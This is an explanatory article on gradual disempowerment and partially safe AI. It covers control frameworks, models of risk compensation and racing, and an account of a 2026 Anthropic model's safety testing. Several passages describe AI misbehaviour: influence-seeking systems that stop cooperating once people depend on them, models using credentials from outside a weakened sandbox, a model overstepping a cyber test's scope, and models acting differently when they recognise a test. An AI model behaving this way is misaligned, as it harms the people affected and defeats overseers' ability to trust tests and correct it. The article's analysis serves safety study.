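# Gradual disempowerment and system-wide failure from partially safe AI

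## What partial safety and gradual loss of control mean

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. A better-known AI risk is that a powerful system might seize power outright. Gradual disempowerment happens instead as companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another, usually for sensible reasons, until they find they can no longer steer the result. The systems they rely on may be fairly safe, which is part of the difficulty, because people don't build institutions around machines that fail every day.

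### Safe enough to use

A partially safe AI system behaves acceptably in most tested conditions but still fails in ways its makers cannot rule out or fully predict. Today's general-purpose systems fit this description. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment on the law blog Inside Privacy, current systems can still invent information, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice without warning, and no combination of current methods entirely eliminates such failures.

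Suppose a company buys an AI system that reads its suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. The system's capability is what it can do at its best, such as handling a three-page invoice in two currencies. Its reliability is how dependably it handles thousands of ordinary invoices. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a note on the same assessment by the sustainable-development institute IISD, says that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

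Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when inputs or conditions are unusual or hostile. For example, an invoice-processing system might receive a coffee-stained scan, or an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden text telling it to approve payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts robustness as one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency (whether repeated runs on the same invoice give the same result), predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and the seriousness of its failures. All four are independent of capability, so a buyer can't infer that a new version is more reliable because it is more capable.

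Alignment concerns what the system is working towards. If the vendor trained it to clear the invoice queue, it may approve doubtful invoices even if it is capable and reliable.

Assurance is the evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the process of producing that evidence. In the invoice case, it might consist of trial runs on last year's paperwork, a paid attempt to fool the system, and an audit of the first month's payments. The value of this evidence depends on how well the system's purpose was defined beforehand. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defining a system's purpose and assessing whether it works as specified as separate research tasks. The invoice case shows why, since the system could pass every test against a specification whose writers forgot that suppliers change their bank details.

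Delegation is giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle, as the company does when it has the system pay invoices. Verification is checking that the output is correct and does what people wanted. A company with limited assurance can make up for it with verification, such as having a clerk check every tenth invoice. Much of the worry about partially safe systems is about whether human checks like this will continue.

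### What it takes to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, when the outcome is not already certain. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or an honest lottery win, because no method can reliably produce one.

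Their definition of control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to cope with the disturbances it meets, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. For example, a heater too weak for a blizzard cannot hold a room at 20°C, however good its thermostat. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently in line with the goals of the whole. Put simply, people are in control when they can set goals, notice deviations and correct them. Each of these abilities can weaken while people keep the formal authority to give orders.

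An organisation's control over its goals can weaken when managers let AI tools draft its strategy. Chin and colleagues argue that these tools favour short-term measures such as revenue growth and market share because they are easy to track. The organisation's stated objectives may then drift from its actual values "without any single decision being clearly wrong", even though the board still votes on every plan. The mechanism is plausible, but while Chin and colleagues name a firm that sells AI analysts, they don't name one whose goals demonstrably drifted this way.

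Chin and colleagues discuss a real case from May 2026, when Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on 18 May, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took its slogan as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool that an employee had allegedly asked for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, none raised the historical connection, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Chin and colleagues classify the case mainly as one of misaligned goals, but it looks at least as much like a failure to notice a problem. The AI seems to have played a modest part, since the same process would have approved a similar mistake by a human copywriter.

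Correcting a mistake takes the means to do it as well as the authority. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human agents. Klarna slowed its hiring and its workforce shrank. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna's managers had full authority over customer service throughout, but for a while they lacked the staff to exercise it. The loss of control was limited because people with the right skills were still on the labour market.

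Control in this sense always belongs to someone at some level, and losing it at one level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at another. For example, a delivery company can lose control of a truck and still deliver the parcels. People can also lose control without a machine gaining it, as when a court receives more AI-generated evidence than it can handle and loses some control over its proceedings.

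### Sudden takeover and slow loss

People can lose control of AI gradually even if no system with goals of its own deceives or overpowers those responsible for it, as one would in a sudden takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, distinguishes this "erosion of control" from two faster routes, in which someone releases a dangerous AI agent or automated AI research outruns its safeguards. Erosion happens through small decisions that each save time or money. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that competitors copy the first adopters because those adopters succeed. It also summarises the broader argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. The profile acknowledges that capable AI might help people solve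 the problem, and that some versions of "disempowerment" might be pleasant to live in.

Two earlier scenarios frame most of this discussion. The first, *What failure looks like* (2019) by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has two parts with different causal claims.

Part one of Christiano's "What failure looks like" is about measurement. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Machine learning makes it far more powerful, but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. This widens the gap between our ability to persuade people and our ability to help them find out what is true, or between our ability to reduce reported crime and our ability to prevent crime. At first people notice bad measures and fix them, which works for a while. As the world grows more complicated, fixing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people automate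 that too, using another measurable target. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really will be getting richer.

The second part concerns how training could select for systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, since performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because a wide range of goals would lead to influence-seeking. But training also adjusts systems step by step, and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to behave well just to gain influence. If influence-seekers spread, they stay useful until society could no longer recover from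 many automated systems failing together, and then they stop cooperating. Leaders might find that they have kept only "nominal authority", as when a general issues an order and nothing happens.

Part two therefore builds up slowly and ends fast, which blurs the contrast between gradual loss of control and takeover. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing lets readers imagine a loss of control without robot armies. Shulman argued that the armies in such a world would be automated too, and that AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling military force.

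Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) instead places the cause in competition among many actors. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors instead of one. In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated firms trade with one another ever faster, regulators lose track, and goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need to live. The outcome is the same when Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace instead of dropping out.

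The causal claim is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excludes people from control, regardless of who takes which step. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. So making one company's AI safe would leave the outcome much the same. Such processes can also be good, and Critch endorses a proposal for competing private regulators as one that might protect society.

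The least convincing part of the story is that a firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders would go on to ruin them. One possible explanation is that a board that meets its automated chief executive every week is slower than a rival board that does not, so each board drops the meetings. All of them would prefer a general agreement to keep the meetings, but none can arrange one. The argument depends mainly on whether companies and states could make such an agreement. If they can, well-aligned systems would probably help them do it, and the pressure Critch describes would be much weaker.

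### The chain and where it can break

Together, these arguments suggest a sequence of five steps from a better product to a loss of control. The invoice system can illustrate each step.

1. Safety improves in part. The vendor cuts errors from one invoice in fifty to one in a thousand, and the errors that remain are the strange ones. If the improvement is complete enough for the job, the chain stops here.
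2. Use spreads. The company raises the payment limit and other companies buy the system. A regulator, an insurer or plain caution could hold use where it was.
3. Checking and skill decline. The clerk who has found nothing wrong for weeks looks less closely, and new staff never learn what a bad invoice looks like. Regular drills and spot checks might prevent this, and so might better checking tools.
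4. Faults interact. The supplier, the bank and the auditor may all use systems with correlated errors, meaning mistakes that fall on the same cases, so that one system does not catch another's. As Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns, a shared failure can look just like genuine agreement. The result would be an ecosystem-level failure, a harm that comes from how systems and institutions interact and that testing each system alone would not reveal. Systems that differ enough, or firm limits on any single payment, would contain it.
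5. Correction becomes harder. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), gave the extreme version: once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to take it back. A company that keeps a manual process alive, or can rehire as Klarna did, escapes this step.

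Any step can fail, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would be completed about one time in three. The number is only an illustration, and the steps need not occur in strict order, but a convincing case for one step does little to support the others.

Much of the rest depends on feedback. Balancing feedback limits a change, as when a room cools and a thermostat turns on the heat. Reinforcing feedback accelerates a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a murmur becomes a howl. In the accounts department, less checking means fewer discovered errors. This makes the system look safer, which justifies even less checking. An embarrassing overpayment provides balancing feedback because it prompts the clerk to start checking the files again.

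Reinforcing feedback can die out or keep growing. If each wrong entry in the ledger causes, on average, half of another one, 100 errors grow to 200 in total and then stop spreading. If each causes 1.1 others, the number keeps growing until somebody steps in. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that dampen from failures that diverge, and regard this distinction as more important than whether a system fails at all, since every complex system does.

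Balancing feedback can also fail by acting too slowly. A public inquiry that reports after the skilled staff have retired, for example, may come too late to restore what they knew. Christiano adds that people who are good at catching small failures may never see the medium-sized one that would have moved them to act on the larger risk. A year in which the accounts department reports no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself, because the checks may be working well or may have stopped finding problems.

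## Why a safer system may be deployed until the total risk is no lower

The step from better safety to wider use has the most formal theory behind it of any in the chain. In several models, developers' response to a safety improvement can cancel part or all of its benefit, and in a few cases make things worse. The outcome depends largely on whether developers were holding back before the improvement.

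### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for governments and foundations that fund alignment research, describes a "dangerous valley", a range of safety levels in which deploying a system benefits its developer but not society. Below this range, the system is so unsafe that even a selfish developer would not deploy it, while above it deployment is good for everyone. The valley exists because of an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the decision.

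Suppose, for example, that society would lose 1,000 from a failure and the developer would lose only 100, since most of the victims are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Deployment is worth 20 to society and 10 to the developer. The developer gains if the risk of failure is below 10 per cent (10 ÷ 100), but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent (20 ÷ 1,000).

At a risk of 15 per cent, the developer would expect to lose 5 by deploying the system, so it doesn't. Researchers then cut the risk to 5 per cent. The developer now expects to gain 5, so it deploys the system, leaving society with an expected loss of 30. Society would have done better if the researchers had left the risk at 15 per cent or cut it to 1 per cent.

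The valley is wide in this example because the developer gets half of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm, so it tolerates five times as much risk as society should. The example also assumes that the developer would have waited without the safety research. If it had planned to deploy at 15 per cent risk anyway, society's expected loss would have been 130, and the research would have reduced that loss by 100.

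Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could refuse any deployment riskier than society will accept. They also suggest a "windfall clause", in which developers agree to give away profits above some very high threshold, which leaves them less to gain from a risky deployment. Limiting the number of companies that can deploy dangerous systems would also help, because one is enough to push everybody into the valley. Legal liability is another remedy, but it can deter too much deployment. If the developer in the example had to pay the full 1,000, it would hold back any system with a risk above 1 per cent, including some that society would want.

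A valley can also occur before release, when a company decides whether to train a model that might be dangerous during training. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment research to be very beneficial overall, provided its funders take precautions.

### A developer that can choose how far to go

In the valley, the developer chooses only whether to deploy the system. Real developers also choose how capable to make it and how widely to use it. Using a system more widely or boldly because it has become safer is called risk compensation, and it offsets some or all of the safety gain. In a model with only one developer, the economist Philip Trammell shows that the added risk can exceed the gain.

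In this model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Deployment either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the probability of survival is exp(−C/S). More capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. A catastrophe counts as zero. The developer therefore maximises

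exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Adding a little capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, or doesn't deploy at all if S is less than k. Substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives exp(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive and the developer deploys.

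The table uses k = 1. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on how much capability the developer can usefully deploy.

| Safety work S | C chosen, no limit | Survival | C chosen, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, but the developer triples the amount of capability. Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy for carrots. People buy more carrots when each one costs less, and the developer chooses more capability when each unit carries less risk.

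The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 4.1 as S goes from 2 to 4 to 10. But someone for whom life without AI was worth 10 instead of 1 would value the same three choices at 6.7, 6.1 and 7.7, and would prefer no deployment, which is worth 10. The valley's conflict of interest therefore returns when the people exposed to the risk have more to lose than the developer.

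Survival is lower still if the developer overestimates the system's safety. Guest and colleagues warn separately that alignment work can create a false sense of security by making a system look safer than it is. If S is 4 but the developer believes it is 8, the developer chooses C = 7 instead of 3, and survival drops from 0.47 to 0.17.

With the limit of 3, safety work first lowers survival and then raises it. The rise comes once the developer has run out of useful ways to exploit the extra safety and can no longer offset it. Survival doesn't return to 0.61 until S reaches 6. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If airliners crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would board them and fewer planes would crash than do today. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, since passengers gain very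 little from a recklessly flown plane.

### Whether developers are holding back

The result therefore depends on whether safety concerns are keeping developers well below the level of capability they would otherwise choose. If they are, better safety leads developers to deploy more capable systems. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work has little effect on which systems they deploy and makes those systems less dangerous.

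The evidence from other technologies is mixed in a way that roughly fits this account. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no compensation. Compensation seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where going slightly faster can win a race and fear of crashing is one of the main things holding drivers back. Ordinary motorists gain less from speed. Compensation can also take years to appear, which makes it easy to miss, though driverless cars are now a real test of whether it happens.

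An obvious objection is that AI developers don't seem to be holding back much. Trammell largely accepts this about the systems of 2024, which were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI. The worry is about later systems that promise enormous benefits if they work but carry a serious risk of disaster. A developer might hesitate to deploy one, and a safety advance might then persuade it to go ahead.

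Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be an early example. It made chatbots more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. But it also made chatbots more useful, so companies had a good commercial reason to release them whatever they thought about the risk. Better evidence would be a finished model that a company held back for a stated safety reason and released once it had a fix.

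Some safety work could also encourage developers to hold back. Tests that reveal how dangerous a system is don't make it safer to use, so they create no safety gain for the developer to offset by deploying it more. They may also bring the most optimistic developer's view of the risk closer to everyone else's, which matters if that developer is the one that goes ahead.

### Adding rivals

Developers can also use extra safety to beat their rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring a model in which each company picks a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can therefore field a stronger system. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, and every company then chooses again.

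Suppose a company can sell a fast version of its system with a 10 per cent risk of disaster or a slow version with a 5 per cent risk, and it sells the slow one. A breakthrough then halves the risk of both. If a rival is close behind, the company may switch to the fast version, which gives customers a better product but brings the risk back to 5 per cent. If the company had already been selling the fast version, the breakthrough would have cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5.

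Such a company is at what Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements always reduce risk there. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care least about safety. Among somewhat cautious companies, a small improvement may not reduce risk at all, and only a large one is certain to help.

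Modeling Cooperation says that total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the improvement works equally well at all levels of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in one particular mathematical way. It calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell's model has no race, but it also assumes that safety work makes every level of capability safer in the same proportion. Real safety techniques often don't carry over to more capable systems, so a developer that pushed ahead would get less protection than the formula implies. This is a reason to expect that developers who understand the problem will increase capability less in response to safety improvements, and that those who don't will have more accidents.

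The model also has a fixed performance boundary. If the same research helps engineers build stronger systems, the boundary moves outwards and some compensation returns.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent, numerical model of partial compensation. Three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. The companies share the danger of a catastrophe, but a faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, each puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and does not offer it as a forecast.

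Gan then requires every company to spend 25 per cent on safety. The companies respond by raising capability research to 75 per cent, all they have left, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent. If they had kept capability research at 50 per cent, the chance would be about 46 per cent by Gan's equations. The extra capability research therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction, but the safety rule is still well worth having.

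They speed up because safety knowledge now builds faster, so waiting another month removes less danger, while the reward for arriving early is unchanged. This also explains why a speed limit works so well in the model. A shared rule that delays arrival by at most twelve months, with safety spending still at 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent, which is better than a fivefold increase in safety spending achieves without a speed limit.

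Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so in the model it can reduce risk but doesn't slow the race.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. The companies' research share falls from 50 per cent to 8 if arriving early matters half as much to winning the prize, and rises to 95 if it matters twice as much. The model also leaves out the money companies earn from customers along the way, which in reality limits how much computing power they can divert to research.

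There is some evidence about how people behave in a race like this, although it comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

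The experiment found no significant difference in how often people played unsafely when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90. If people adjusted their boldness to the danger, they should have played unsafely more often at 60 per cent. Among the 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to take risks, but that result was weaker. Both results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance.

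This is mildly reassuring about risk compensation, because people who race regardless of the danger won't race much harder when it shrinks. Making the technology safer should therefore make them safer. But it also means that danger alone is unlikely to slow a race down. Companies whose failures mostly harm other people have even less reason to be careful than these players, whose setbacks hurt only themselves.

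### When a weak rule lowers safety

If developers won't hold back voluntarily, regulators can set a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum can reduce safety if it is too low and applies to the wrong company. In the paper's model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can add safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

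In the simplest version, with no regulation, the generalist and specialist companies split the revenue equally. The generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach at least 0.49. Safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the minimum, because the generalist can now rely on the law to make the specialist reach it. The companies' revenue deal also changes, giving the generalist about 88 per cent and leaving the specialist with no profit.

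A drop of 0.01 hardly matters, but the same formulas can produce larger ones. If the companies keep splitting the revenue equally and the minimum is 0.38, the generalist does best by spending nothing on safety, which earns it 0.19 instead of the previous 0.1875. The specialist does just enough to meet the minimum, so safety falls by about a quarter, from 0.50 to 0.38.

Here, one company leaves the safety work to another. This differs from risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a product is safer. It happens only when the required minimum is below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway, and the danger is greatest when the rule applies mainly to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version of their model where companies invest only in safety, there is always some minimum of this kind that backfires, as long as both companies get a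 share of the revenue.

The remedy in the model is to regulate both companies. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each would willingly have invested more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law assures each that the other will. The boards in Critch's story needed a similar agreement to keep meeting with their automated chief executives. The evidence is purely theoretical, though, and a real specialist that could choose among several generalists would be harder to exploit.

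### The doomed climber

In the models so far, safety work can help under the right conditions. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give a more sweeping argument that safety work makes things worse. The paper, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, presents the argument as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion few people would accept.

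They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
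3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Unlike Trammell's model, the argument doesn't depend on developers responding to safety. AI gets more powerful with time, so a measure that only postpones the first failure makes that failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to measures like sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't help it become more dangerous.

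Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because just making disasters rarer would also make them later and therefore larger. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this claim for three reasons. First, every safeguard depends on a bottleneck, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch, whose reliability is limited. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while damage requires none. Third, even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, a single period in which safety falls behind is enough for a disaster.

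These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain. If the chance of a failure is 10 per cent this year and halves every year after that, there is about an 81 per cent chance that none ever happens. A ceiling on reliability would eventually stop the halving and make a failure certain in the long run. But if the chance settled at one in a thousand a year, the average wait would be a thousand years, and knowing that failure was certain would be little help in deciding what to do now. The argument would then depend on the claim that the eventual damage grows without limit.

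Mitigation targets the second premise. If there is a net under the climber, a higher fall needn't be a worse one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation runs into the same barriers, and that it may spread failures out in time, so that some come earlier, at lower power, and some later, at higher power. This raises the average damage if damage rises steeply with power. Suppose damage is the square of an AI system's power. A failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of a failure at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average. The answer works only while damage keeps rising steeply, and a good mitigation measure stops it from doing so. For example, a bank that refuses any single payment above £10,000 limits the damage from one bad instruction, however clever the system that sent it.

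Cappelen and colleagues concede part of this. They imagine fixing handles to the mountain, which make the climb easier and also give the climber something to grab if she falls. She may climb higher because of them and still expect a fall to injure her less. Restricting which files and accounts an AI system can reach seems to work the same way, since it prevents some failures and limits the damage from others. If many safety measures do both, the argument applies to far fewer of them than its conclusion implies.

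Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but say its size is the wrong thing to judge them by. Some think a larger failure would teach us more. Others think the benefits of AI along the way could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a reckless gamble. The best case for holism is their own example, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because the town is now hit first, but we should obviously still save it.

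Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure AI will cause a catastrophe whatever we do, and that destroying the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more money and cause the catastrophe sooner. They admit that the overall effect is complicated, but the example weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If AI would fail once at power 2 and again at power 8, preventing the small failure makes the first failure worse but the total harm smaller. Their argument therefore holds only if the small failure would stop people from making AI more powerful, or at least change how they do it.

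A minor failure by an unsafe system may be useful if it warns people of larger risks. About the closest AI has come to this was in 2023, when Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned chatbot known as Bing or Sydney. Guest and colleagues think existing techniques could probably have made it behave better, and that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use them. The chatbot did little harm and made many more people aware of the alignment problem, whereas the techniques might not have worked on more capable systems.

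Online readers of Cappelen and colleagues raised two objections. First, the measure many safety advocates want most is a pause in development, and the third premise doesn't apply to a pause because it would keep AI from becoming more powerful. Second, developers are rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align their systems. If so, a small failure may not stop them either, in which case letting it happen would achieve nothing. Sydney alarmed a lot of people, but AI companies went on to build far more powerful systems.

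## A model that behaves better in tests but is harder to test: Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that misbehaved far less than one of its predecessors in an important safety test. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

### What Anthropic tested and who got access

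*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through two verification programmes. The safeguards are meant to stop harmful users and do much less to stop the model from overstepping its instructions while working for an honest user, so findings about the model's own conduct also matter to the public using Fable.

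Anthropic reported its tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it section by section. The tests covered help with biological threats, cybersecurity skills, resistance to hidden instructions, cheating during training, honesty and attempts to leave a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, examined its internal workings and reported on its conduct in a pilot.

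In one test, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in 3.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 therefore did about as well as Opus 5.5, and its large improvement over Mythos 5 partly reflects how badly Mythos 5 behaved.

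### How the risk came to be rated low

Anthropic rates the risk that Mythos 5.2 will behave unsafely in high-stakes settings as "low". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 rated the same risk "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" in September, after incidents had left the company less certain. Mythos 5, which overstepped in 39 per cent of scenarios, therefore originally had a lower risk rating than Mythos 5.2, which overstepped in 3.1 per cent. This makes sense if the rating depends on how much Anthropic can justifiably believe about a model as well as on the model's test scores.

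Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an incident from that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access and without the public version's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

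Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the reasoning behind the ratings at length, and the Mythos 5.2 system card updates it. The report argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that an unknown, severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If a model did have such a fault, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

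The "very unlikely" claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed the training to produce bad behaviour, facts about how Anthropic trained these models, and the tests themselves. Together these can make a strong case even if each is only moderately good evidence, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. But much of the experience with earlier models also comes from tests, so a model that behaves differently in tests would weaken at least two of the four at once. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

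Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that such ratings come down to judgement, since Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise a little, and decides whether the rise is enough to matter. Outside checks only partly address this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary. METR thought that the model probably couldn't fully automate such research. This finding concerns the model's capabilities, but the alignment rating depends at least as much on how the model tends to behave.

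### What recognising a test does to the evidence

AISI also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave equally well the rest of the time, but its test results can't establish that, just as a restaurant's hygiene score means less if the kitchen can tell when the inspector has arrived.

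Two things have to be true before awareness makes a test misleading. The model must suspect a test more often during tests than in real use, and its suspicion must change what it does. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and *b* the share of real uses in which it does. Let *s* be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and *n* its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

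real rate − test rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*n* − *s*).

If either bracket is zero, the test result is accurate. AISI's 96 per cent is an estimate of *a* alone. If a model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of its real work, it would behave the same way with customers as it does in tests.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's sandbox cases, and never overstepped in those. Its 3.1 per cent overstepping rate would then come entirely from the other 4 per cent of cases, and it would have overstepped in about 78 per cent of them (3.1 ÷ 4). If it never suspected a test in real use, it would overstep there twice as often as Mythos 5 did in the sandbox. The two figures alone can't rule this out, but there is no reason to believe it, and the calculation combines results from two different tests. The figures are equally compatible with a rate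 of 3.1 per cent in real use.

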